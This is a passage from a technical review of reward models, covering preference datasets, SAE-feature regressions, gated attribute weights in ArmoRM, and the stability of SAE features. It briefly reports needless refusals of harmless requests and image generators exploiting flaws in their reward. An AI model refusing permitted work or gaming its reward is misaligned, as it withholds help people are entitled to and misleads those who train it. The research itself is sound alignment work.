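| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH | engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
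| Tulu 3 mixture | fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 points | 15% |

Refusing therefore tends to lose in LMArena and the Tulu mixture and to win in the other two. The LMArena feature has a broader description than the others, so part of its −31 points may come from needless refusals of harmless requests. But Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the feature was most active and found that the refused requests were toxic and that voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. A different mix of harmful and harmless requests can't explain those votes. A more likely reason is that LMArena visitors judge answers to their own requests and usually want what they asked for, such as an explicit story.

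Because each dataset has its own SAE, features from different datasets can be matched only by their descriptions. To compare the datasets more directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 descriptions, had GPT-5-mini apply each one to 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets, and ran the same regression on its judgements. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the 12 properties. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them.

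These results show that reversals happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common reversals are, because the researchers picked descriptions that looked interesting. Other preferences had the same direction across datasets. People preferred direct, relevant answers, and they preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, a direct and practical answer raised the win rate by 36 points, and writing in prose instead of a list lowered it by 48 points. The size of these effects varied. In HH, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised the win rate by only 7 points.

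### Why one description can have opposite effects

Matching features by description is unreliable even within one dataset. With length held constant, a Reddit feature for long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes raises the win rate by 29 points, while another for detailed responses of several sentences with explanations lowers it by 10. Someone looking for "detailed explanation" on Reddit could report a strong preference or a moderate dislike, depending on which feature they found first.

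Using one judge for all the datasets removes some of this ambiguity, since the judge assesses every pair against the same words. But those words can still refer to different things in different datasets. Informality in a Reddit comment can mean a joke or slang, while in a chatbot response it may just mean more exclamation marks and emojis.

The datasets also differ in several ways at once. Movva and colleagues write the probability of a training example as a product:

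P(prompt) × P(responses | prompt) × P(choice | prompt, responses)

A regression coefficient depends on all three factors, but only the last describes people's preferences. On Reddit, people wrote the responses, and a comment counts as preferred if it has at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. The PRISM responses come from 21 language models. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt and was instructed to make them reflect diverse values. The reversal for jokes between Reddit and HH could come from differences in the voters, the questions or the jokes.

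In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators identify as centrist or left-leaning. The way the responses were written probably explains this, as the examples suggest that sustainability was off-topic. When asked for help with an outfit for a formal event, the model recommended renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake. When asked how a beginner could build a website, it began with the environmental impact of web hosting. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn a general penalty for mentioning sustainability and apply it to a question about recycling, where it is relevant.

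Each regression includes only one feature besides length, so its coefficient also picks up the effect of anything that tends to occur with the feature. Movva and colleagues checked for this in one case. LMArena voters disliked responses that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, possibly only because they dislike refusals. The effect remained after controlling for the refusal feature and after removing the 8.8% of pairs in which either response explicitly refused.

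They claim only that the features correlate with people's choices, not that they cause them. They note that a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. To test the influence of the refusal feature, they reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs on which it was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, so the original labels on those pairs had evidently taught the first model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark hardly changed.

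### Finished solutions and good reasoning

A feature can also predict reward because it detects something much simpler than its label suggests. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. It comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where the reward is computed automatically, not from human votes. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a language model's activations as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions.

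A small subset of features separated the two groups cleanly, but they may not be features for good reasoning, since differences in wording and form also distinguished the groups. A simple classifier that only counted words and phrases had an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. A solution's length, whether its reasoning section had been closed, and whether its final answer was in a box together gave 0.70, though with a wide margin of error.

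Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, against 69% of the low-reward ones. In this balanced sample, 310 of the 320 solutions without a box had a low reward, but only 990 of the 1,680 with a box (59%) had a high reward, which is not much better than chance. A missing box mostly identifies solutions that were never finished. A feature that tracked the box would predict reward well in this dataset and be useless in one where every solution is complete, even if the reward followed the same rule in both.

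An SAE from *Llama Scope*, trained on ordinary text, did not separate the groups at all. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their own SAE had mostly fitted the form of the solutions in its training set. They ran the experiment only once and didn't intervene on any feature, so some of the features may still reflect reasoning. Regressions on human choices could have the same problem if annotators reject answers that break off. The coefficient on a "thorough explanation" feature would then include the effect of completeness, and controlling for length would remove only part of that effect.

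### Splitting one dataset by type of conversation

Regressions within a single dataset avoid some of the differences between datasets. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek et al., 2025) analysed 7,960 PRISM conversations. Participants chose whether each conversation would be on an open topic, a topic connected with their values, or one they considered controversial. They rated two to four responses to their opening message on a scale up to 100. Google's Perspective API, a tool for classifying online comments, estimated the probability that each response had properties such as reasoning, curiosity or toxicity.

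Kyrychenko and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each type of conversation to predict which response got the highest rating. Unlike Movva and colleagues, they included all the properties at once.

| Property | Open topic | Values | Controversial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | 0.77 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| Curiosity | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Personal story | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
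| Toxicity | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The coefficient for reasoning is positive in every column, but it is almost twice as large for controversial topics as for open ones, and the 95% intervals for those two don't overlap. The paper translates the coefficients into rises of 11.5%, 26.8% and 32.8% in the odds of winning when the probability of reasoning goes up by 10 percentage points. Those figures are too high because they are a tenth of the effect of an increase from 0 to 1. The correct formula, exp(0.1β) − 1, gives 8.0%, 13.9% and 15.6%, so the effect still differs between types of conversation.

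The curiosity coefficients for open and values-based topics differ by more than two standard errors, so that difference is probably real too. The evidence that toxicity's effect varies by topic is weaker. Its coefficient is statistically significant only for controversial topics, but the estimate for open topics is so uncertain that the two coefficients could easily be equal.

The sign of a coefficient can even depend on how people express their preference, when the same people judge the same responses. Over all conversations, toxicity makes a response more likely to get the highest rating (+0.73) but lowers its rating on average (−0.66). Curiosity shows the same pattern (+0.32 and −0.16). This is possibly because some toxic responses win while others get very low ratings, which carry extra weight because the researchers took the logarithm of each rating. A reward model would learn to reward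 toxicity if trained on the winners but to penalise it if trained on the ratings.

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) found more uniform preferences in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 pairs from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and asked it to explain each choice. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons, and 21 categories, such as clarity, accuracy and humour, covered more than 89% of them. When 50 people picked the most likely reasons for choices from the dataset, they selected "other" only 8.35% of the time. The same categories were useful for every topic.

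This is evidence for a shared list of reasons rather than for constant effects. How often each reason applied varied a lot by topic. For example, humour mattered in questions about the arts but almost never in questions about computing. The method also can't detect whether a feature's effect changes sign, because GPT-4o had to phrase every reason as wanting more of something. Thoroughness explained 39% of the choices and conciseness 15%. A regression with one coefficient for the amount of detail would average over these two groups of choices and might show only a moderate preference for more detail.

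### Differences between annotators

A coefficient for a whole dataset can also average over people who disagree. Many Community Alignment annotators rated enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate a separate coefficient for each person. They assume that annotator a's coefficient for feature j comes from a normal distribution:

βⱼₐ ~ N(βⱼ, τⱼ²)

Here βⱼ is the average coefficient across annotators, and τⱼ measures how much annotators differ. They disagreed most by far over prose and lists. The average coefficient for prose was −0.37 with a τ of 0.42, so although most annotators preferred lists, an estimated 18% preferred prose. For sustainability, the average was −0.28 and τ was 0.22, so by the same calculation about 10% would favour it.

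Some of this disagreement is related to demographics. The coefficient for prose varied significantly with age, education and gender, and the coefficient for sustainability with country and political views. In PRISM, Kyrychenko and colleagues found that people who wanted AI to reflect their values gave less weight to reasoning than other participants. The difference was 0.29, while the overall coefficient for reasoning in predicting ratings was 1.22, so reasoning still raised ratings in both groups.

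Movva and colleagues then tested whether personal coefficients improve predictions. They fitted a general model on annotators with few ratings. For each of the other annotators, they adjusted only the coefficient for prose, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. The AUROC on the person's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%. This gain is small, but the feature is active in only 16% of pairs, and the gain shows that differences between people persist from one conversation to the next.

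It is less clear whether these differences reflect taste, because annotators started their own conversations. Someone who mostly asks for stories may prefer prose, and someone who mostly plans trips may prefer lists, but the two could agree if they had asked the same question. To separate taste from the effect of the prompts, several annotators would have to judge the same responses to the same prompts, with enough prompts of each kind per person.

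### Does knowing the prompt improve predictions?

One result seems to suggest that context matters little. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) reported in their October preprint that they could predict people's choices about as well from the responses alone as from the prompt and responses together. Their explanation is that a response often reveals what the user asked. For example, a response that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" shows the destination and budget.

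If that is the reason, the features already include the context. PRISM has one feature for giving substantive information when the prompt is about abortion, and another for failing to do so when the prompt is about Israel and Palestine. These features are conjunctive, so each topic has its own coefficient.

The test was also unlikely to detect an effect of the prompt. If the embedding of a prompt and response is roughly the sum of a prompt part and a response part, the prompt part cancels when one response's embedding is subtracted from the other's. Adding the prompt to the regression as a separate input wouldn't help, because it is the same for both responses and their order is random. To detect whether the prompt changes a property's effect, the regression needs interaction terms, which multiply features of the prompt by features of the response.

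In the conference version, Movva and colleagues added such interaction terms. The average AUROC was 0.717 for responses alone, 0.722 with the prompt included in the text and 0.726 with interaction terms. The gain was larger on HH, where the interaction terms raised AUROC from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the fine-tuned reward model's 0.789. HH is also the dataset where the 32 features did worst compared with the reward model, which would make sense if its annotators' preferences depended more on the prompt. The rest of the gap may have other causes, since a fine-tuned model can also detect qualities that a general-purpose embedding misses.

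A property's effect can reverse on some prompts even if accounting for the prompt improves average accuracy only slightly. Suppose a property distinguishes the two responses in 10% of pairs, and annotators prefer it in three quarters of those pairs and reject it in the rest, depending on the prompt. Ignoring the prompt would make a regression get only 2.5% of all pairs wrong, but the property's effect has the opposite sign in every one of them.

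## Reward models whose weights vary with the prompt

Some developers build reward models that weight each attribute differently depending on the prompt. If these models clearly beat comparable models with fixed weights, that would suggest fixed weights miss something. The best-known example is ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Reber and colleagues tested with rewrites. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, arguing that fixed weights are too rigid. They think safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw an unsafe response, and much less when the user wants help with a maths problem.

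### How ArmoRM computes a score

ArmoRM starts from a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B, whose weights stay frozen. A regression layer turns the final hidden vector into 19 scores for named attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety, verbosity and code readability. This layer is trained on ratings from eight datasets, on a common scale from 0 to 1.

A small separate network, the gate, takes the hidden vector at the end of the prompt and outputs one weight per attribute. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The gate learns to set them from about a million preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

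Most of the attribute scores rise with verbosity, so adding them up with positive weights would favour long answers. To prevent this, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score v from each attribute score rᵢ. They choose the multiple λᵢ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. For a prompt x, the reward is

R = Σ gᵢ(x) (rᵢ − λᵢ v) = Σ gᵢ(x) rᵢ − v Σ gᵢ(x) λᵢ

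where gᵢ(x) is the weight from the gate. Verbosity is also one of the 19 attributes, but a multiple of 1 cancels its own score, so it matters only as a penalty. Its coefficient is −Σ gᵢ(x) λᵢ, which changes with the prompt although every λᵢ is fixed.

Suppose there are only two other attributes, helpfulness with λ = 0.6 and safety with λ = 0.1, and that a response has a verbosity score of 0.8. With invented weights for two prompts, the penalties are:

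| Prompt | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Verbosity coefficient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.44 |
| Which medicines are dangerous together? | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.16 |

The same verbosity score lowers the reward almost three times as much on the vaccine question as on the medicine question. But a longer answer may also be more helpful. If an edit raises verbosity by 0.2 and helpfulness by 0.15, the reward rises by 0.025 on the vaccine question and falls by 0.01 on the medicine question.

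Because the weights are never negative, raising one attribute's score alone can't lower the reward. The gate can still reverse the effect of a property that raises one attribute and lowers another. Suppose refusing adds 1 to the safety score and subtracts 1 from the helpfulness score. With weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, refusing raises the reward by 0.6. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it lowers the reward by 0.8.

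The length correction is less flexible because each λᵢ is the same for all prompts. If helpfulness rises steeply with verbosity on essay requests but hardly at all on factual questions, a single λ will correct too little on the essay requests and too much on the factual questions.

### A varying weight and a conjunctive feature

Let c(x) be 1 for one kind of prompt and 0 for all others, and let f(y) be a feature of the response. If the gate gives this feature a weight of a + b·c(x), its term in the reward is

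(a + b·c(x)) f(y) = a·f(y) + b·[c(x) f(y)]

The product in square brackets is a conjunctive feature, and its coefficient, b, is fixed. In the refusal example, a weight of −2 + 4H on F gives −2F + 4HF, the formula that reproduced the table of rewards.

The same step works for any number of prompt types. With 19 attributes and 10 types of prompt, a gate needs 190 weights, and a model with fixed coefficients needs 190 conjunctive features with those same numbers as coefficients. The two designs can therefore give identical scores, though they differ in whether the context is stored in the weights or in the features. If the gate's weights change smoothly from prompt to prompt, a finite list of types only approximates them.

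*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) proves that fixed mixing weights can achieve strictly less than weights that depend on the input. This might seem to contradict the point above, but the paper is about mixing several language models rather than attribute scores, and its proof holds those models constant and assumes that the best weights differ between inputs. *Evolutionary Soups* also claims, in one step of the proof, that a model with fixed mixing weights gives the same response to every input. That can't be literally true, since such a model still reads its input. Similarly, a reward model with a fixed head can respond to context through its hidden vector.

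ArmoRM also shows that a constant multiplier is a design choice. Each attribute score is a dot product with the hidden vector, so the gated sum is equivalent to a single reward head w(x) that changes with the prompt. If someone trained an SAE on ArmoRM's hidden vectors, feature i's coefficient would be w(x)·dᵢ, so an auditor could not calculate one value for all prompts.

### What an auditor can read

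ArmoRM is easy to interpret for any single prompt because it assigns a weight to each of 19 named attributes. The gate that produces those weights is much harder to interpret because it has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and roughly 6.3 million parameters. An auditor has to run the gate on many prompts and look for patterns, and will miss a bad weight that appears only on a rare kind of prompt.

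With conjunctive features, the auditor reads each coefficient once, and a rare context may have its own entry in the dictionary. But this works only if the feature's label includes the context, and the refusal labels in *SAFER* did not. I expect a gate to be easier to audit when there are only a few broad attributes and prompt types, and a dictionary to be easier when the exceptions are narrow and well labelled.

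An attribute can also have a large weight but little effect on which response wins. In the human ratings from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 64% of the variance in complexity but only 2% of the variance in helpfulness. Two answers to the same prompt tend to be about equally complex, so a large weight on complexity mostly changes both scores by a similar amount.

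An attribute's definition can also depend on context. *CDR-Bench* (2026) gives HelpSteer2's definition of verbosity as the amount of detail "relative to what the prompt asks for". By this definition, 300 words may be very verbose for a yes-or-no question and terse for an essay, so a fixed penalty on verbosity penalizes the same word count differently depending on the prompt. ArmoRM's verbosity ratings come from the earlier dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), whose guidelines describe a low-verbosity response as direct and without extra wording. What counts as extra presumably depends on the question too.

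### Fixed weights on named attributes

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained reward models that predict five attributes and combine three of them with the same weights on every prompt:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Complexity and verbosity get no weight. Because a linear layer produces the attribute scores, their weighted sum is equivalent to a single ordinary reward head.

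These weights are poor evidence of what people value. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose them because they best separated preferred from rejected responses on the prompts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Helpfulness and correctness are also so highly correlated in the human ratings (0.94) that swapping their weights would typically change a response's score by about 0.06 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 2 between responses. ArmoRM has the same problem because it includes several near-duplicate objectives, such as helpfulness ratings from two datasets. Its gate could shift weight between these from prompt to prompt with little effect on the reward.

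The link between an attribute and overall quality also depends on which responses people rated. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness was 0.63 in HelpSteer but 0.50 in HelpSteer2. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest it fell because stronger language models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses, almost all of which were coherent.

A reward model may not need separate attributes to be accurate. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (*HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024) trained one version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The five-attribute version scored 92.4 on RewardBench and the helpfulness version 93.0. Annotators judge helpfulness with the prompt in view, so a model trained to predict their ratings can learn how helpfulness depends on the prompt without a gate. But neither version had a gate, so the comparison doesn't show whether a gate would have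 helped.

### SparseRM's nonlinear head

*SparseRM* uses SAE directions, but its features have no fixed coefficients. It selects 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. It measures how far the hidden vector extends along each of these 256 directions and feeds the measurements into a small network with 512 hidden units, which outputs the score. Because the network is nonlinear, the effect of increasing one measurement depends on the other 255, so an auditor can list the features but can't rank them by coefficient.

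The choice of features also affects accuracy less than one might expect. The table gives accuracy on a safety dataset and on TruthfulQA for different inputs to the head.

| Input | PKU-SafeRLHF | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE activations | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole hidden vector | 94.7% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within 3 points of the selected ones, so here, as with SARM, high accuracy says little about the labels.

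The researchers suggest that their features remain stable when the data change. Their evidence is that SparseRM filtered newly generated responses for training slightly better than a model using the whole hidden vector did. But they selected the features and trained the head separately for each dataset, so this result can't show that a feature has the same effect on safety questions as on factual ones.

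### Why leaderboard gaps don't settle the question

Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-weight SARM scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2 and ArmoRM scores 66.5. SARM leads on safety (91.3 against 82.2) and on staying focused on the question (96.0 against 76.6), while ArmoRM leads on maths (66.1 against 63.9).

The models differ in much more than their weights. Zhang and colleagues trained SARM's lower layers on 80,000 preference pairs that the Skywork team collected, while ArmoRM has a frozen network and older training data. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which has no SAE, scores 71.8, so a model can beat ArmoRM by 5.3 points without interpretable features.

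On the original RewardBench, however, the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM scored 90.8 on the main categories, while the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, which has fixed weights, scored 88.8. But the HelpSteer2 model learned from only about 10,000 pairs of responses, and a 340-billion-parameter version scored 92.0.

### Comparisons on the same base model

ArmoRM also scored higher on RewardBench than the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network (89.0 versus 83.6, with an extra category included). The gains were largest on difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). However, ArmoRM added attribute ratings, a length correction and new preference data as well as the gate, and any of these could explain the improvement.

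Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't report a version with fixed weights, although training one would take little compute. Any fixed weighting of ArmoRM's attributes is a linear head on the frozen hidden vector, so an experimenter could train such a head on the same million pairs and compare it with the gate. If the gate performs better, the frozen vector probably lacks some of the conjunctive features that a fixed head needs, though training the whole network further might create them.

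*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, from image generation. It describes penalties for images that exploit flaws in the reward, with a gate that first checks whether each penalty is relevant to the prompt. Compared with applying the penalties to every prompt, the gate raised the win rate by 0.109 with Gemini as the judge and by 0.094 with GPT-5.4. A detector that took the prompt into account could presumably have achieved the same result without a gate.

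Gates can also depend on the response. In one experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a language model trained better with a reward gated on correctness than with a plain sum of reward terms. By the same algebra, this gate creates conjunctive features, such as "correct and concise". But a gate with a constant setting did worse than one that adapted, so part of the benefit may come from changing the reward at the right time during training. That part would not be evidence about whether people's preferences vary with context.

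## Matching reward heads and features between training runs

Suppose a developer trains a reward model twice on the same comparisons, starting from different random weights. An auditor who wants to know whether refusal has the same coefficient in both models first has to find the refusal feature in each. Each reward head is a list of 4,096 numbers, but comparing the two lists directly is unreliable. The axes of a hidden vector have no fixed meaning, so two models can have very different heads and still give every response the same score.

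### The same scores in different coordinates

Take a reward model with R = w·h and any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Replace every hidden vector h with Ah, and the head w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The new score is

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h

so no response's score changes. If each feature direction dᵢ becomes Adᵢ, the same cancellation keeps every coefficient w·dᵢ as it was.

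In the toy scorecard with citations and wordiness, the head was (0.6, −0.8), the hidden vector was (2, 0.5) and the reward was 0.8. If A flips the second axis, the head becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the hidden vector becomes (2, −0.5), but the reward is still 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The direction for wordiness changes from (0, 1) to (0, −1), so its coefficient is still −0.8. Yet the cosine between the old and new heads is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.28. An auditor who compared only the heads might conclude that the two models disagree, although they give every response the same reward.

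In a realistic model the cosine would more likely be close to zero. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096 = 0.016, so randomly rotating a model's axes would leave the new head almost perpendicular to the old one.

Rotations and flips preserve lengths, but other matrices don't. Suppose A doubles the first axis. The head becomes (0.3, −0.8), the hidden vector (4, 0.5) and the direction for citations (2, 0). SAE developers rescale directions to length 1, so this one becomes (1, 0) again. The coefficient of citations is then 0.3 instead of 0.6 and the activation is 4 instead of 2, so only the contribution, 1.2, stays the same. If A halved the axis instead, the coefficient would rise to 1.2, and citations would replace wordiness as the feature with the largest coefficient.

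None of this changes the signs, but an auditor who ranks features by size needs a measure that doesn't depend on how the axes are scaled. One option is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of the feature's activation over a fixed set of texts. Stretching an axis increases one factor and decreases the other by the same ratio, so their product stays the same. To compare two reward models, the auditor also has to divide each model's products by the size of its typical reward gap, because the models' scores have different units.

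The cosine between two heads is informative only if both take the same hidden vectors as input, for example from the same frozen network. Even then, it can be misleading. The heads (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.32, but if the second entry of the hidden vector is the same for every response, both heads give the same reward gap between any two responses.

### What equal outputs imply about hidden vectors

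The algebra allows any invertible matrix, but it doesn't show that a matrix relates two trained models at all. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that one must, for a large family of models, if the models make identical predictions. The family includes language models such as GPT-2, which predict the next word by comparing the last hidden vector with one output vector per word. If f(x) is the hidden vector for text x and g(a) is the output vector for word a, the logarithm of the odds of word a over word b is

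(g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

Two models with the same predictions have the same odds, so this number must be equal in both. Each pair of words gives one such equation. If f(x) has M entries, M independent equations determine it, and the solution has the form f′(x) = A f(x), with the same matrix A for every text. Getting M independent equations requires at least M + 1 words. In the smallest GPT-2, f(x) has 768 entries and the vocabulary is about 50,000, well above the minimum of 769.

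A reward model has only one output, so equal scores give a single equation, w·h(x) = w′·h′(x), for 4,096 unknowns. If h had two entries and w = (1, 0), the first entry would have to equal the reward, but the second could be anything. One model might store the number of citations in the second entry and another the number of jokes. Then no matrix would turn one model's vectors into the other's, even if their scores always agreed. A model with 19 attribute scores, like ArmoRM, would give 19 equations, still far fewer than 4,096.

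Real models never make exactly the same predictions, so Roeder and colleagues also tested how well the theorem holds approximately. They ran four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and measured how strongly the models' hidden vectors correlated after the best linear transformation. The last layers were much more similar across models than the earlier ones, as the theorem suggests. In a separate image experiment, networks became more similar when they had more training data or more hidden units.

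Even a perfect match would show only that two models represent text in the same way. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that this theorem relates learned representations to each other, not to the true factors behind the data. Two reward models trained on the same biased comparisons could have the same features for length, with the same coefficients, and both be wrong about what people want.

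### How much a single score leaves in the last layer

Training towards a single number may also remove most other information from the last layer. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) describes this effect in networks that learn to predict n numbers. Late in training, the last hidden vectors lie close to an n-dimensional subspace, and the weight vectors of the final layer span the same subspace. With a single number, the subspace is a line along w. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that the collapse also occurs in earlier layers.

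If a reward model collapsed completely, its hidden vectors would all lie on one line, and an SAE would need only two features. One would point along w and be active on good responses, and the other would point the opposite way and be active on bad ones. With a head of length 1, their coefficients would be +1 and −1. These would be the same in every context and every collapsed reward model, but an auditor would learn from them only that good responses score higher than bad ones.

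Reward model training may well end long before this happens. Reward models learn from comparisons rather than target numbers, start from a language model whose last layer contains a lot of information, and are often trained on each comparison only once. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse* also finds no collapse when training has no regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. The extent of collapse is easy to measure in any reward model with public weights by calculating the share of the variance of h that lies along w. This share would be almost 100% after full collapse, and about 0.02% if the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions.

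If the share is high, an auditor could move the SAE to an earlier layer, which may retain more information, but the features would then lose their fixed coefficients.

### Ten reward heads on one network

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) compared reward heads that take the same hidden vectors as input. They first trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small open chat model from Google, as a reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs until the loss fell to 0.3. Then they added nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten heads for another half pass over the data.

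These ten reward models share everything below their heads, although the paper's introduction describes them as independently trained. Each head has 2,048 weights, so training continued on only 20,480 of the roughly two billion weights. Any difference between the ten scores for a response must therefore come from the heads.

Banerjee and colleagues scored the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench. The variance of the ten scores for a response ranged from 3 to 14, or a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7 points. The score gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied a lot between heads, so the heads don't just differ by a constant.

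The heads could still differ mainly in scale. If one head gave every response twice the score another did, the gaps between scores would also double, but both heads would rank every pair the same way and their coefficients would have the same signs and order. Banerjee and colleagues report neither the cosines between the heads nor the share of pairs on which the heads disagree, so we can't tell from their variances how far the coefficients differ.

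Much of the variation may be left over from the heads' random starting weights, since all ten heads trained on the same data with the same loss. The learning rate started at 0.00001 and decayed over 2,060 steps. The optimiser, AdamW, typically changes a weight by no more than the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. Common methods start a layer of this size with random weights of about 0.01 to 0.02, so most of the randomness probably remained after training.

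This leftover randomness could be large enough to explain the results. Random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 give the score a standard deviation of 0.02 times the length of the hidden vector h. If that length is 100, the score has a standard deviation of 2 points and a variance of 4, close to the average that Banerjee and colleagues found.

Longer training would probably bring the heads closer together. Fitting a head to a frozen network is logistic regression, which has a single best solution if annotators are somewhat inconsistent and the hidden vectors vary in every direction. The heads would converge most slowly along directions in which the training responses hardly vary. Differences along those directions barely affect the scores of typical responses, but they could affect the score of an unusual response more.

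Training one SAE on the shared hidden vectors would allow a direct test of whether coefficients recur across the same ten heads. The features and activations would be identical for every head, so each feature would have ten coefficients, and an auditor could count the features whose coefficients kept the same sign. Retraining the whole reward model also leads to disagreement in scores, but it changes both the hidden vectors and the head, so it can't isolate the coefficients.

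### How many SAE features recur

Even for a single reward model, the coefficients depend on the SAE, which is trained with its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Feature numbering is arbitrary, so they matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

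Two SAEs trained from different random seeds on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Comparing more seeds slowly increased the share of features with a match, but about 35% of the features across nine Pythia-160M SAEs still appeared in only one.

Features without a counterpart could still have a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but its alignment with the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. An auditor who read the labels from only one SAE could therefore miss some well-defined features.

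In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement among 96 TopK SAEs they trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Their test was easier to pass because it required a cosine of 0.7 between decoder directions only. Their dictionaries were also smaller.

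The result also depends on the type of SAE. The table gives some of their figures for GPT-2.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Features in almost every run | Features in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activation size | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In *IR³*, Beigi and colleagues used TopK, which reconstructs the hidden vectors best of the three types but has the least stable features. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK more dependent on the seed. Training longer made the TopK features more stable, but after 10 billion tokens about 8% still appeared in almost no other run.

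The features that recurred were also the more important ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the hidden vectors and GPT-2 predicted the next word. Removing stable features did far more damage, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for how rarely those are active. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Stable features more often involved phrases or broader meanings.

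This is encouraging for an auditor who cares more about refusals or flattery than punctuation. But both studies used ordinary language models, and a feature that matters little for predicting the next word could still have a large coefficient in a reward head.

### When the directions change but the subspace doesn't

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions of unstable features changed from run to run but together covered much the same part of the space, so these features aren't just noise. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Different SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well.

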